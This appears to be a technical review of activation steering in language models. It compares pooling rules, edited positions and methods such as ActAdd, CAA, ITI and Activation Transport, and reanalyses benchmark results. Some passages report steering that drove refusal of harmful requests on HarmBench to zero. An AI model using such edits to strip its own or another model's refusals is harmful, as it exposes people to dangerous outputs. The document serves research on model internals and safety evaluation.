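# Selecting and pooling activations in inference-time steering of language models

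## What activation steering edits and which choices it requires

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by editing its activations, the numbers it computes while it runs. The model's weights, which are set in training, don't change. To make a model write less toxic text, for example, researchers run toxic and non-toxic sentences through it, record the activations for both, find how the two sets differ, and shift the activations in the non-toxic direction whenever the model generates text. A few hundred sentences are typical, but Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, steered models with a single pair of words, "Love" and "Hate".

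Fine-tuning and prompting are better-known ways to change a model's behaviour. Fine-tuning alters the weights through further training, and prompting alters the text that the model receives. Turner and colleagues point out that steering can be applied at any strength, whereas a word is either in the prompt or not. But steering needs access to the model's internals, which commercial interfaces generally did not offer when they wrote.

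Every steering method must specify which activations to edit (the support) and how to reduce the activations of a whole text to the few numbers from which it computes the edit (the pooling). The common choices come from papers published between 2021 and early 2025, and they differ more than one would expect from their similar formulas.

### How a transformer turns text into activations

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. The transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from a token's vector and adds the result back to it. This running vector is called the token's residual stream. In GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model on which Turner's group ran many of its experiments, the vector has 1,600 entries.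 Each entry is a coordinate, which some papers call a neuron or unit.

A layer contains two main blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens, through several attention heads that work side by side. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, write its contribution as

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \sum_{h=1}^{H} Q_l^h \,\mathrm{Att}_l^h(P_l^h x_l)$$

Here $x_l$ is the residual stream at layer $l$. The matrix $P_l^h$ maps it into the smaller space of head $h$, $\mathrm{Att}$ brings in information from other tokens, and $Q_l^h$ maps the result back to full width. The heads' outputs are combined only by addition, so one can edit a single head's output without changing the others. In models that generate text, a token receives information only from earlier tokens, so only the last token's activations can reflect the whole text.

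The feed-forward block (or MLP, for multilayer perceptron) processes each token separately. In its basic form, it expands the vector with a linear map, applies a non-linear function to every entry, and uses another linear map to shrink the result. The intermediate entries are also activations, and some methods edit them instead of the residual stream.

Normalisation layers usually come before both blocks. They rescale a token's vector to a standard size and multiply each coordinate by a learned factor, so the effect of a steering edit depends on its size relative to the vector it is added to. Turner and colleagues found that a vector computed from "Anger" minus "Calm" was effective at ten times its original length, which made it nearly ten times as long as the activation they added it to. They roughly estimate that about 90% of the next layer's normalised input then comes from the steering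 vector and the rest from the prompt. They were surprised that the output stayed coherent.

After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for each possible next token, picks one of those tokens, appends it to the text, and repeats the computation for the new token.

All the activations of one text thus form a three-dimensional array. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, describe it as $M \times L \times K$, where $M$ is the number of coordinates, $L$ the number of layers and $K$ the number of tokens. For simplicity, they treat $M as equal in all layers, although feed-forward blocks are usually wider inside than the residual stream. A text of 100 tokens in GPT-2-XL gives 160,000 numbers in the residual stream of a single layer, and every generated token adds another slice to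 the array.

### From source texts to an edit

*Implementing activation steering*, a tutorial for beginners, breaks the procedure into three steps: choose a layer and a module inside it, define a steering vector, and add the vector while the model runs. It also describes the difficulty in the second step. A word or sentence gives one vector per token, and two texts may have different numbers of tokens, so one cannot simply subtract one text's activations from the other's.

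An invented model with one layer and two-coordinate activations is enough to show the calculation. Two source texts have the wanted property and two lack it. Each pair of numbers is one token's activation, and each of the three columns on the right gives the result of one pooling rule.

| Source text | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Mean | Maximum | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, with the property | (3, 0) | (4, 4) | (5, 2) | (4, 2) | (5, 4) | (5, 2) |
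| B, with the property | (4, 2) | (2, 6) | none | (3, 4) | (4, 6) | (2, 6) |
| C, without it | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| D, without it | (2, 4) | (4, 2) | none | (3, 3) | (4, 4) | (4, 2) |

After pooling, every text has one vector $z$, whatever its length. The most common way to get a steering vector from these is the difference of means,

$$v = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{i} z(x_i^+) \;-\; \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{j} z(x_j^-)$$

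where the $x_i^+$ are the $n_+$ texts with the property and the $x_j^-$ are the $n_-$ texts without it. With mean pooling the two averages are (3.5, 3) and (2, 2), so $v$ = (1.5, 1). Reading only the last token gives (0.5, 2.5) instead, and the maximum gives (1.5, 2.5). The same four texts yield three different directions.

During generation, the method replaces a token's activation $h$ with $h + s\,v$, where $v$ is the steering vector and $s$ is the steering strength. At strength 1, an activation of (2, 5) becomes (3.5, 6) if the vector came from mean pooling and (2.5, 7.5) if it came from last tokens. At strength 2, the mean-pooled vector changes it to (5, 7). The model continues computing from the new activation, so the edit affects all later layers and, through attention, later tokens.

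The direction can also be found with principal component analysis. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) subtracts the activations of paired texts and uses this analysis to find the direction along which the differences vary most. A later survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), describes the same recipe, with activations read at the last token. Another option is to train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of texts and use its weights as the direction. All of these methods need pooled vectors as input, or some other decision about which tokens to use.

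Whatever its direction, a fixed vector takes no account of how much of the behaviour the model already shows in a given context, so adding it at the same strength can lead to different amounts of that behaviour. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) raises this objection, and Zou and colleagues had a related worry about using the same vector for every input. They instead run the current input through the model under two opposed prompts and use the difference between the resulting activations, which they call a contrast vector. They report that it works considerably better than a fixed vector but requires extra computation for every input.

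Strength values do not carry over from one method to another because the vectors differ in length. Turner's group typically used values below 15. Zou's group used 0.25 at several layers at once in its honesty experiment.

### Pooling and support

Pooling takes the activations of all tokens of one text at a given layer and returns a single vector. It is separate from the averaging over texts in the difference of means, though the two are easy to confuse because both are often means. The pooled vector may not resemble the activation of any actual token. For example, the maximum is taken separately for each coordinate, so the value (5, 4) for text A combines the third token's first coordinate with the second token's second coordinate. Selection and averaging can also be combined, as in *Non-Linear Inference Time Intervention* (2024), which averages the activations of the last several tokens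 of a question and its answer instead of using only the final one.

Pooling can also affect which coordinates a method edits. Some methods score each coordinate by how well it separates the two sets of texts and edit only those that separate them well. A common score is AUROC, the probability that a random text with the property has a higher value than a random text without it, with ties counting as half. In the example, mean pooling gives the first coordinate an AUROC of 0.875 and the second 0.75, while using last tokens gives them 0.625 and 0.875. A method that edited only the higher-scoring coordinate would therefore edit the first with mean pooling and the second with last tokens.

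The support of a method is the set of activations it edits, that is, the cells of the array whose values change. The literature uses the word more loosely, for three largely unrelated things.

Selection most often means choosing components: layers, attention heads or single coordinates. A method fixes these in advance, by a search or by a score. The choice matters at every level, down to single coordinates. Turner and colleagues added only the first part of a 1,600-coordinate vector for weddings to GPT-2-XL, and wedding-related words became more frequent fairly smoothly as they included more coordinates. For one prompt, however, the first 1,120 coordinates had a stronger effect than all 1,600, which they could not fully explain.

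An edit's support specifies tokens as well as layers. At a given layer, the edit can apply to the whole prompt, part of the prompt, only the generated text, or both the prompt and the generated text.

The remaining meaning concerns values. Rodríguez and colleagues define a "transport support", more clearly called the observed range, as the interval between a coordinate's smallest and largest pooled values in the texts they want to steer away from. Their method, Activation Transport (AcT), can leave a coordinate unchanged when its current value lies outside that interval. They fit each edit on hundreds of texts and expect the largest errors at the extremes, where there are few examples, so they prefer not to edit there. They apply this restriction when they want to suppress something, but not when they want to induce something.

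Suppose the aim in the example is to move away from texts C and D. With mean pooling, the observed range is 1 to 3 for both coordinates. At strength 1, a token with activation (2, 5) would then move to (3.5, 5). The second coordinate does not change because 5 is out of range. At the next token, the second coordinate may change while the first stays the same. The method checks the range for each value at every token, whereas a list of layers or coordinates stays the same throughout.

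A range computed from mean-pooled activations can exclude individual token activations, because averages vary less than the values that go into them. For example, the second token of text D has 4 in its first coordinate, which falls outside the range even though the range was computed partly from text D.

### ActAdd, and where a method reads and edits

Turner et al.'s Activation Addition (ActAdd) does no pooling. The user supplies two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". The algorithm pads the shorter one until both have the same number of tokens, runs both through the model up to a chosen layer, and subtracts one prompt's activations from the other's at each token position. This gives one vector per position. The algorithm then multiplies the vectors by a coefficient and adds them to the activations of the prompt being steered, one per token, starting with the first.

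Turner and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional model that has one coordinate. The prompt "I love dogs", preceded by a start-of-text marker, has the values −10, 20, 35 and 5 at layer 6. The steering prompt "wedding" has −10 for its marker and 36 for the word, and the opposing prompt is empty, so nothing is subtracted. Adding the steering values to the prompt's values position by position gives −20, 56, 35 and 5. The edit changes the values at the marker and "I", while "love" and "dogs" keep theirs at that layer. If neither the steering prompt nor the opposing prompt is empty, their marker values are the same and cancel, so the edit begins with the first word.

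ActAdd had real but uneven effects in experiments. On 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings for measuring toxic continuations, it lowered the average toxicity score of OPT, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, from 0.134 to 0.112. The perplexity of the text, a measure of how badly another model predicts it, rose from 8.9 to 13.8. For Llama-3-8B, toxicity fell slightly, from 0.114 to 0.108, and perplexity rose slightly, from 6.3 to 6.7. When asked to continue negative film reviews in a positive tone, OPT succeeded in 56% of cases with steering and 45% without, but perplexity more than doubled. Several vectors that had worked in GPT-2-XL, including the one for anger, failed in Llama-1-13B. The user also has to find a layer and a coefficient by trial, usually with a grid search.

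A steering vector computed from a single pair of prompts also captures unrelated differences between them. Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) uses a dataset of pairs instead. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) wrote each multiple-choice question twice, once with the letter of the answer that shows a behaviour and once with the letter of the opposite answer. They took the difference between the two versions' activations at the answer letter and averaged it over all the pairs. They argue that hundreds of diverse pairs reduce the noise found in a single pair.

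CAA reads and edits activations at different kinds of token, a distinction that short descriptions of steering tend to skip. Its reading position, the token whose activation it collects, is the answer letter at the end of a multiple-choice question. Its edited positions are all tokens after the user's prompt, in text that may contain no such letter. The procedure doesn't guarantee that a direction from one kind of token will have the same effect at another, so this has to be tested. In CAA's tests, vectors from answer letters also changed free-form answers, as rated by GPT-4.

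ActAdd reads activations at all tokens of its two steering prompts and edits those at the opening tokens of the user's prompt. Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), from Li's group, reads at the last token of a question followed by its answer and edits each time the model predicts a new token. Methods that pool over all tokens have many reading positions per text but still edit the activations of single tokens. An edit that treats every token alike can sometimes be built into the model. *Whispering Experts* (Suau, Delobelle and colleagues, 2024) does this by multiplying rows of a weight matrix and its bias. An edit that applies only to selected tokens or a limited range of values needs code that intervenes while the model runs.

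### The main methods side by side

Rodríguez and colleagues noticed that nearly all of these edits have the form $\omega a + \beta$, which multiplies an activation $a$ by one number and adds another. ActAdd, CAA and ITI keep $\omega$ at 1 and differ in how they compute $\beta$. AURA, the method in *Whispering Experts*, has no $\beta$ and shrinks the coordinates that best detect toxic text. Of Rodríguez and colleagues' own two methods, Mean-AcT shifts each coordinate, and Linear-AcT shifts and rescales it. They listed the methods in a table with columns for the formula, the support and the pooling. The table below is based on theirs, corrected against the original papers.

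| Method | Pooling | Support | Type of edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActAdd | None; one difference per aligned token | Residual stream at one layer; opening tokens of the prompt | Shift |
| CAA | Single token, the answer letter | Residual stream at one layer; all tokens after the user's prompt | Shift |
| RePE | Last token for concepts; none for functions, where every response token counts separately | Residual stream at one or more layers | Shift, conditional shift, or removal of a direction |
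| ITI | Last token of question and answer | Outputs of selected attention heads; every newly predicted token | Shift, in units of the standard deviation |
| Det0 | Maximum | The highest-scoring coordinates | Set to zero |
| AURA | Maximum | Coordinates with AUROC above 0.5, outside the attention blocks; all tokens | Scale towards zero |
| Mean-AcT | Mean | Coordinates in any layer; optionally only within the observed range | Shift |
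| Linear-AcT | Mean | As for Mean-AcT | Shift and rescale |

The entry for ActAdd changes most. Rodríguez and colleagues list it in their table as using the last token, which does not match its algorithm. For one-word prompts such as "Love" and "Hate", this hardly affects the vector, because only one position differs. It matters more for another of the original pairs, "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly". There, ActAdd adds a whole sequence of differences, and a last-token version would discard all but one.

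The table in the Activation Transport paper lists the formula for Det under the name Detzero (Det0). It attributes the method to *Self-conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models* (Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff, 2021) and gives it $\omega = 0$ and $\beta$ equal to the mean of the target texts. That formula describes the original 2021 intervention, which brings a concept into the output by setting chosen coordinates to their typical value in texts that contain the concept. Suau and colleagues later named that version Det and used Detzero for the variant that sets the same kind of coordinates to zero to remove a concept. Anyone who implemented Det0 from the table would therefore build Det instead.

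In representation engineering (RePE), Zou and colleagues choose token positions according to what they want to capture. For concepts such as truthfulness, they use the last token by default. For functions, meaning processes such as lying, they collect a vector at every token of the response, because they reason that the model has to carry out the function anew for each token. RePE can also edit several layers. In the honesty experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, they added contrast vectors at eight layers, every third one from layer 8 on.

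AURA's experiments cover only linear layers outside the attention blocks. ITI scales each head's shift by the spread of that head's activations. CAA takes activations at the answer letter.

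## Pooling token activations into one vector

Methods pool activations largely to save storage. With $N$ source texts of $K$ tokens each, and $M$ coordinates in each of $L$ layers, keeping every activation would mean storing $N \times M \times L \times K$ numbers. Rodríguez and colleagues give this as the reason most methods reduce each coordinate's $K$ values in a text to one. In one of their setups, they edit 52 normalisation layers of Gemma2-2B, a small model, with 2,304 coordinates in each layer, or 119,808 numbers per token. At four bytes per number, 1,000 texts of 100 tokens would take up about 48 gigabytes without pooling and about 0.5 gigabytes with it.

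Storage matters less for a plain difference of means, because a program can add each token's activation to a running total and then discard it. Linear-AcT has to keep the values because it sorts them across all texts for each coordinate. Pooling also produces one vector per text, which suits datasets that label whole texts. A dataset of toxic sentences, for example, has one label per sentence, even though most words in a toxic sentence may be harmless.

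### The rules and a four-token example

In the formulas below, $h_k$ is the activation vector of token $k$ at the chosen layer, $h_{k,j}$ is its $j$th coordinate, and $z$ is the pooled vector. The columns on the right show the result of each rule for a single coordinate over four tokens, with values 0, 0, 8, 0 in a text with the concept and 1, 1, 1, 1 in a text without it.

| Rule | Formula | With the concept | Without it | Difference |
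|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | $z = h_K$ | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Mean | $z = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} h_k$ | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| Maximum | $z_j = \max_k h_{k,j}$ | 8 | 1 | +7 |
| Minimum | $z_j = \min_k h_{k,j}$ | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Window of the last $w$ tokens (here $w = 2$) | $z = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{k=K-w+1}^{K} h_k$ | 4 | 1 | +3 |
| Attention-weighted | $z = \sum_k \alpha_k h_k$, with $\alpha_k = a_k / \sum_i a_i$ | 5.6 | 1 | +4.6 |
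| Every token kept | none; $h_1, \dots, h_K$ enter separately | 0, 0, 8, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | +1 on average |

For attention weighting, $a_k$ is the attention that token $k$ receives, averaged over the layer's heads. The example assumes weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.1 in both texts. If the 0.7 weight were on the first token instead, the difference would be −0.2.

A steering vector computed from last tokens would lower this coordinate, while one computed from means or maxima would raise it. A vector computed from means could also lower it if the text with the concept were longer. If that text had 16 tokens and still only one 8, its mean would be 0.5, below the other text's mean of 1.

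The pooling rules also produce edits of very different sizes. If the edit applies to every generated token, max pooling's shift of +7 adds 28 to this coordinate over four tokens, although the coordinate totaled only 8 in the text with the concept. Mean pooling's shift of +1 adds 4, which equals the difference between the two texts' totals.

Keeping every token makes each one a separate data point, as in some transport methods with clustered maps. Longer texts then have more influence on the difference of means. In the earlier example, the average of texts A and B was (3.5, 3) after mean pooling, but the average of their five tokens is (3.6, 2.8).

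### A benchmark of 19 rules

Papers on steering usually use one pooling rule without trying others. *POOLBENCH* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 rules on the same data. The benchmark covers 17 concepts, such as academic tone, toxicity, hedging and contrast, and three models: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Its 37,693 passages come from public datasets, and most are 300 to 500 tokens long. For nearly every concept, Agarwal took about 700 passages with the concept and 700 without it, trained a linear classifier on their pooled vectors, and measured its AUROC on held-out passages. The table gives each rule's average AUROC over all concepts and models, and its average rank among the 19, where 1 is best.

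| Rule | AUROC | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical (mean of the means of four chunks) | 0.7799 | 4.70 |
| Mean, using only the ten best attention heads | 0.7727 | 6.76 |
| Attention-weighted | 0.7702 | 7.82 |
| Mean | 0.7700 | 6.97 |
| Words linked by grammatical dependencies (defective) | 0.7700 | 7.30 |
| Mean of activations scaled to length 1 | 0.7692 | 7.97 |
| Last piece of each word | 0.7688 | 7.06 |
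| Content words | 0.7684 | 6.85 |
| Subjects, verbs and objects | 0.7677 | 7.33 |
| Last 16 tokens | 0.7659 | 12.30 |
| One random token | 0.7649 | 7.88 |
| Last token | 0.7640 | 13.12 |
| Last 8 tokens | 0.7605 | 13.67 |
| Last 4 tokens | 0.7597 | 13.42 |
| Maximum | 0.7475 | 11.64 |
| Named entities | 0.7377 | 12.42 |
| Start-of-text marker | 0.6633 | 13.33 |
| Rare words weighted more heavily | 0.6057 | 16.45 |
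| First token | 0.5018 | 13.00 |

Most of the pooling rules score about the same. Hierarchical pooling scores 0.016 higher than using the last token, and the plain mean scores only 0.006 higher. On Llama the last token beat the mean, 0.777 to 0.767, but on Mistral it scored 0.751 against the mean's 0.768. A single random token did about as well as the last one, which suggests that almost any token carries some trace of a passage's style.

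The averages include six easy concepts, such as academic tone, on which most rules are close to perfect. On six concepts of medium difficulty, hierarchical pooling beat the last token by 0.042 to 0.113. Agarwal reports that hierarchical pooling's overall lead over the last token is statistically significant, as are 77 of the 171 differences between pairs of rules. The published ranks barely support the first claim, because two average ranks must differ by at least 8.07 for the difference to be significant, and these two differ by 8.42. By the same standard, only 15 pairs differ significantly, not 77, and the plain mean does not differ significantly from the last token.

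It is also unclear why hierarchical pooling scored highest. The rule splits a passage into four roughly equal chunks, averages each chunk, and averages the four results. When the chunks are equal in length, this is the plain mean. In passages of 300 tokens or more, each token's weight is within about 3% of its weight in the plain mean. A difference this small is unlikely to raise AUROC by 0.010, so the code may not match the printed formula. The paper also prints the same formula for the first token and the start-of-text marker, even though they scored 0.502 and 0.663. The dependency rule's parser found no matches in any passage, so that rule always returned the plain mean. The benchmark gives some support for averaging over the whole passage instead of reading the last token, but it does not reliably show which average is best.

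### Concepts that score below chance

Causation, hedging, contrast, legal formality and frequent negation lower the averages. Agarwal gives AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.41 for the first four. Chance is 0.5 and the stated margin of error for a single test fold is about 0.03, so these scores are below chance, meaning the classifier tended to rank passages without the concept above passages with it. Agarwal nevertheless calls all five concepts near chance and concludes that the models do not represent them in a usable form at the chosen layer.

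The likely cause is how Agarwal made the negative examples. For these concepts, each negative example copies a positive passage but removes or replaces the telltale words, so every passage has a near-copy with the opposite label. The benchmark uses five-fold cross-validation, in which the classifier trains on four fifths of the passages and is tested on the rest. If a passage and its near-copy fall into different folds, the classifier learns from the copy to associate the subject matter with the opposite class. It then tends to get the held-out passage wrong, whereas a classifier that found no signal would score 0.5.

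Near-copies cannot fully explain the low scores, because frustration and conditionality have the same kind of negatives and score between 0.70 and 0.90. Perhaps their signal is strong enough to outweigh the effect. Agarwal also tried a reference method that weights tokens by gradients, and it scored just as poorly on the five concepts. That doesn't rule out the near-copy explanation, because the reference method would have the same problem if it used the same folds. Keeping each passage and its copy in the same fold would test the explanation directly.

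The first-token rule shows how these five concepts distort the ranking. The first token contains no information about the rest of the passage, so the rule scores about 0.50. Yet its average rank of 13.00 is slightly better than the last-token rule's 13.12. The first-token rule would average about 13 if it ranked first on the five concepts, where the other rules score about 0.4, and near the bottom on the other twelve.

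The distortion may also hide part of the benefit of averaging. On Llama, hierarchical pooling leads the last token by only 0.003 over all 17 concepts, although it leads by at least 0.042 on each of the six medium ones. It must therefore do worse than the last token on some of the others, most likely the five below chance. On those, a vector that captures more of a passage's content would make the classifier's mistakes more consistent.

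### From detection to steering

The method for computing a direction from the pooled vectors seems to matter more than the pooling rule. Averaged over all rules, concepts and models, the difference of means scored 0.737 and the weights of a logistic-regression classifier scored 0.731. Principal component analysis scored 0.706, and a variant labelled RepE scored 0.591. Agarwal notes that the gap between the best and worst methods, 0.147, is about nine times the gap between hierarchical and last-token pooling.

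That ratio depends heavily on which entries one compares. The two best construction methods differ by only 0.006, while the best pooling rule beats the one that favours rare words by 0.174. The low RepE score also needs caution, because the original method from Zou's group applies principal component analysis to paired differences and so may be closer to the variant that scored 0.706.

Good detection did not lead to good steering. Agarwal added each direction to the model's activations at 12 strengths, with ten prompts per concept and rule, and used a classifier to count output tokens that express the concept. The measure is the change in this count as a share of all output tokens,

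$$\mathrm{SCP} = \frac{N_{\text{steered}} - N_{\text{baseline}}}{T}$$

where $T$ is the number of output tokens. Most averages were within 0.05 of zero. The rule based on the best attention heads and the attention-weighted rule ranked second and third in detection, but their average effect on the output was near zero or negative. The plain mean had small but more consistent effects. A further test checked whether steering also increased a related concept, and only four of the 17 concepts responded strongly enough for Agarwal to interpret the result.

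Agarwal concludes that steering is limited by the models' representations, not by the pooling rule, but the data are too weak to establish this. The rules' steering effects differed by 0.005 to 0.015, which Agarwal places at the edge of random variation between generated texts, so the experiment could hardly have shown that one rule steers better than another. The choice of layer may have contributed to the small differences. Agarwal chose the layer at which mean-pooled activations were easiest to classify, and in Llama this was the last of 32. A vector added there can shift the probabilities of the next token, but no later layer can process it.

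### Four rules for removing toxicity

Rodríguez and colleagues tested how pooling affects steering by using four pooling rules to fit Linear-AcT to toxic and non-toxic sentences on Gemma2-2B. In their toxicity experiments, the model continues 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and a classifier labels the continuations. They measured damage to the model's general abilities with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

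| Pooling | Toxic continuations (%) | MMLU accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4.17 | 53.06 |
| Minimum | 0.77 | 45.85 |
| Maximum | 1.80 | 47.01 |
| Last token | 0.47 | 48.49 |
| Mean | 0.70 | 51.87 |

Last-token pooling removed 89% of the toxicity and mean pooling 83%, but last-token pooling lowered MMLU accuracy by 4.6 points and mean pooling by only 1.2. The two methods differ in toxicity by 0.23 points, only somewhat more than the reported variation (0.17 for the last token and 0.10 for the mean). They differ in MMLU accuracy by 3.4 points, far more than the variation in that measure. Minimum and maximum pooling did worse than mean pooling on both measures.

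The experiment tested all four rules only at full strength, so it does not show how each rule trades toxicity removal against damage at other strengths. A weaker edit fitted to last tokens might do less damage than the full-strength version and still remove as much toxicity as the mean-pooled edit.

The observed range could explain part of the pattern. Mean pooling should narrow this range, so Linear-AcT would edit fewer values, remove slightly less toxicity and do less harm to other abilities. Refitting without the range restriction would show how much of the difference remains.

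### Sparse features and the maximum

In *CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2026), by contrast, the maximum worked well and the mean failed. *CorrSteer* pools the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of raw activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list. These directions are called features, and the autoencoders for Gemma-2 2B have about 16,000 of them per layer. At each token, every feature has a value of zero or more, and most are zero. For example, a feature might be active only in expressions of refusal, whereas a raw coordinate is usually non-zero at every token.

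CorrSteer runs the model on a task and pools each feature over the tokens that the model generates. It then computes the correlation between the pooled value and success on the task, and selects the feature with the highest positive correlation in each layer. The coefficient for feature $i$ is its average pooled value over the $n_+$ successful answers,

$$c_i = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{j:\,y_j>0} z_{i,j}$$

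where $z_{i,j}$ is the pooled value in answer $j$ and $y_j$ is positive if the answer succeeded. During generation, the method adds $c_i$ times the feature's direction to the residual stream, starting at the last prompt token. The pooling rule thus affects both which features the method selects and how strongly it applies them.

Cho and colleagues compared three rules on Gemma-2 2B. Scores are percentages.

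| Benchmark | Tokens generated | No steering | Maximum | Mean | All tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1 | 52.23 | 56.32 | 56.32 | 52.91 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version | 1 | 30.30 | 31.00 | 31.00 | 30.16 |
| BBQ, clear questions about social groups | 1 | 75.42 | 76.53 | 76.53 | 75.00 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | 1 | 59.10 | 62.08 | 62.08 | 57.98 |
| HarmBench, harmful requests refused | up to 512 | 44.64 | 67.50 | 0.00 | 47.14 |
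| XSTest, safe and unsafe requests handled correctly | up to 512 | 86.35 | 87.30 | 53.65 | 86.35 |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | up to 256 | 3.63 | 3.80 | 3.76 | 3.73 |

On four of the seven benchmarks, the model generates a single token, so the maximum and the mean are equal. On SimpleQA they differ by 0.04 points. The evidence against the mean therefore comes from HarmBench and XSTest. Cho and colleagues used XSTest only for evaluation, so they must have selected its features on another benchmark, probably HarmBench, and the two failures may well not be independent. The HarmBench features come from only 108 examples, and the score with the maximum had a standard deviation of 8.8 points across five random splits.

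The all-token rule gave different results from the other two even when the model generated only one token, so it must include tokens from the prompt. Its results are more informative about where to read activations than about how to pool them.

### Does averaging dilute sparse signals?

Cho and colleagues argue that the mean fails because it dilutes features that are active at only a few tokens. For example, a feature that reaches 8 at one token and is zero at the rest of a 400-token response has a mean of 0.02.

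A simple model shows when dilution matters for detection. Suppose that a coordinate has independent random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ at each of $K$ tokens, and that the concept adds $\delta$ at $m$ of them. The mean then rises by $m\delta/K$, while averaging reduces the noise to $\sigma/\sqrt{K}$. The separation between texts with and without the concept, in units of this noise, is

$$d = \frac{m\,\delta}{\sigma\sqrt{K}}$$

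If a concept adds $8\sigma$ at one of 400 tokens, the mean separates texts with and without the concept by $d = 0.4$, an AUROC of about 0.61. The maximum would separate them almost perfectly, because noise alone rarely exceeds $4\sigma$ in 400 tokens. If the concept instead adds $0.2\sigma$ at every token, the AUROC is above 0.99 for the mean, about 0.65 for the maximum and about 0.56 for the last token.

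This fits Agarwal's results. The maximum scored lower than the mean on raw activations, and many of the concepts, such as tone, run through a whole passage. Differences between pooling methods are smaller in practice than in the model, because noise at neighbouring tokens is not independent and attention carries information forward to the last token.

However, dilution does not explain the HarmBench score. A feature's mean cannot exceed its maximum, so dilution should weaken the edit. A very weak edit would leave the refusal rate near its unsteered value of 44.64%, but the rate fell to zero.

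The XSTest score suggests that, with mean pooling, the automatic classifier found no refusals in either benchmark. Of the 315 prompts in XSTest, 169 are safe, so a model that never refused would be right on only those 169 and score 53.65%, which is the reported figure. The model may have complied with every request, or it may have produced broken text, which the classifier would not count as refusal. When Cho and colleagues doubled the coefficients of an edit that had worked, the refusal rate on HarmBench fell from 60% to 7.5%, which they describe as model collapse.

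Mean pooling probably led the method to select different features. If all responses were equally long, dilution would not affect selection, because dividing every pooled value by the same number does not change a correlation. But a refusal may be one sentence, while a harmful answer may be hundreds of tokens long. A feature that is active once in each response then has a much higher mean in the refusals, whatever it represents, so mean pooling can favour features that indicate length. Selecting features with one pooling rule and setting their coefficients with the other would show which step failed.

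Cho and colleagues switched from maxima to means for GSM8K, a set of maths word problems with long worked solutions, because coefficients based on maxima were too large for stable steering. The four-token example has the same problem, since it adds a peak value at every token. Even with means, steering lowered average accuracy on GSM8K from 54% to 40%, with a standard deviation of 24 points across three runs.

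### Mean and last token in multilingual steering

A text's language shows in most of its tokens, so the mean should capture it well. In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, Kirtane and Huang (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to help it solve maths problems in 12 languages after reading six worked examples in English. For each language, they built pairs of source texts containing the same six questions and answers, one text in English and one in the other language. They subtracted the pooled English activations from the pooled activations of the other text and averaged the differences across pairs. They then added the resulting vector to activations in the prompt, choosing the layer, strength and edited positions separately for each language on validation questions.

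Without steering, the model solved 61.0% of the problems on average. Mean-pooled vectors raised this to 65.9%, while last-token vectors lowered it to 59.9%. Mean-pooled vectors did better than last-token vectors in 11 languages and tied with them in Japanese, where neither changed the score. Last-token vectors reduced accuracy in seven languages. Scores move in steps of 1.19 points, which implies 84 test questions per language, so the overall pattern is clearer than the result for any single language, which is uncertain. Random vectors scaled to the same length as the mean-pooled ones reached 62.4%, also higher than the last-token vectors.

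Kirtane and Huang explain that the mean includes information about the language from the whole text, whereas the last token may be punctuation or reflect its position more than the language. Their source texts also put the last token at a disadvantage, because the worked solutions were in English in both versions and the answers were numbers, so both texts probably ended in the same tokens. If so, any difference between the last activations came from what attention carried forward from the questions. Source texts that ended in the target language might have produced a better last-token vector.

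## Source texts and reading positions

How well a pooling rule works depends on what the source text contains and where it ends. For example, the last token falls just before the model's answer if the text stops at the question, but at the end of the answer if the text includes one. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) therefore treat the source text and the reading positions as a single choice, which they call activation source selection. They compare several options while keeping the rest of the method fixed.

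### Before and after the behaviour appears

Let $p$ be a text that stops just before the wanted behaviour, $a$ a continuation that shows it, and $h_{\ell,t}(x)$ the activation of token $t$ at layer $\ell$ when the model reads text $x$. Ye and colleagues define the execution-boundary state, or boundary state for short, as the activation at the final token of $p$,

$$b_\ell = h_{\ell,|p|}(p)$$

where $|p|$ is the number of tokens in $p$. Once the first $k$ tokens of the continuation have shown the behaviour, the activation at the latest token is a post-realisation state,

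$$r_{\ell,k} = h_{\ell,|p|+k}(p \oplus a_{1:k})$$

where $\oplus$ joins two texts. Suppose a source text tells the model to use plenty of emoji and then asks about evening habits. The end of the question gives a boundary state, and a token that follows several emoji in the answer gives a post-realisation state.

Activations collected from text full of emoji may let a classifier detect emoji without making the model write more of them. An average over a whole answer reflects both the text already written and the text to come, because a model halfway through a cheerful answer is also preparing the next cheerful word. Ye and colleagues call such averages mixed states.

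### Six sources for the same edit

Ye and colleagues steered three chat models towards 20 targets, using 16 source texts per target. Eleven targets were everyday things to mention, such as cats or coffee, and seven were moods or styles. The other two were refusing every request and giving nonsensical answers. They computed vectors with up to five methods, including the difference of means, and added them only during generation. For each source text, they tried a grid of reading layers, edited layers and strengths, and kept the best score. A generation succeeded if another language model judged that it showed the target and was readable. This model agreed with independent annotators on 87% of 400 outputs.

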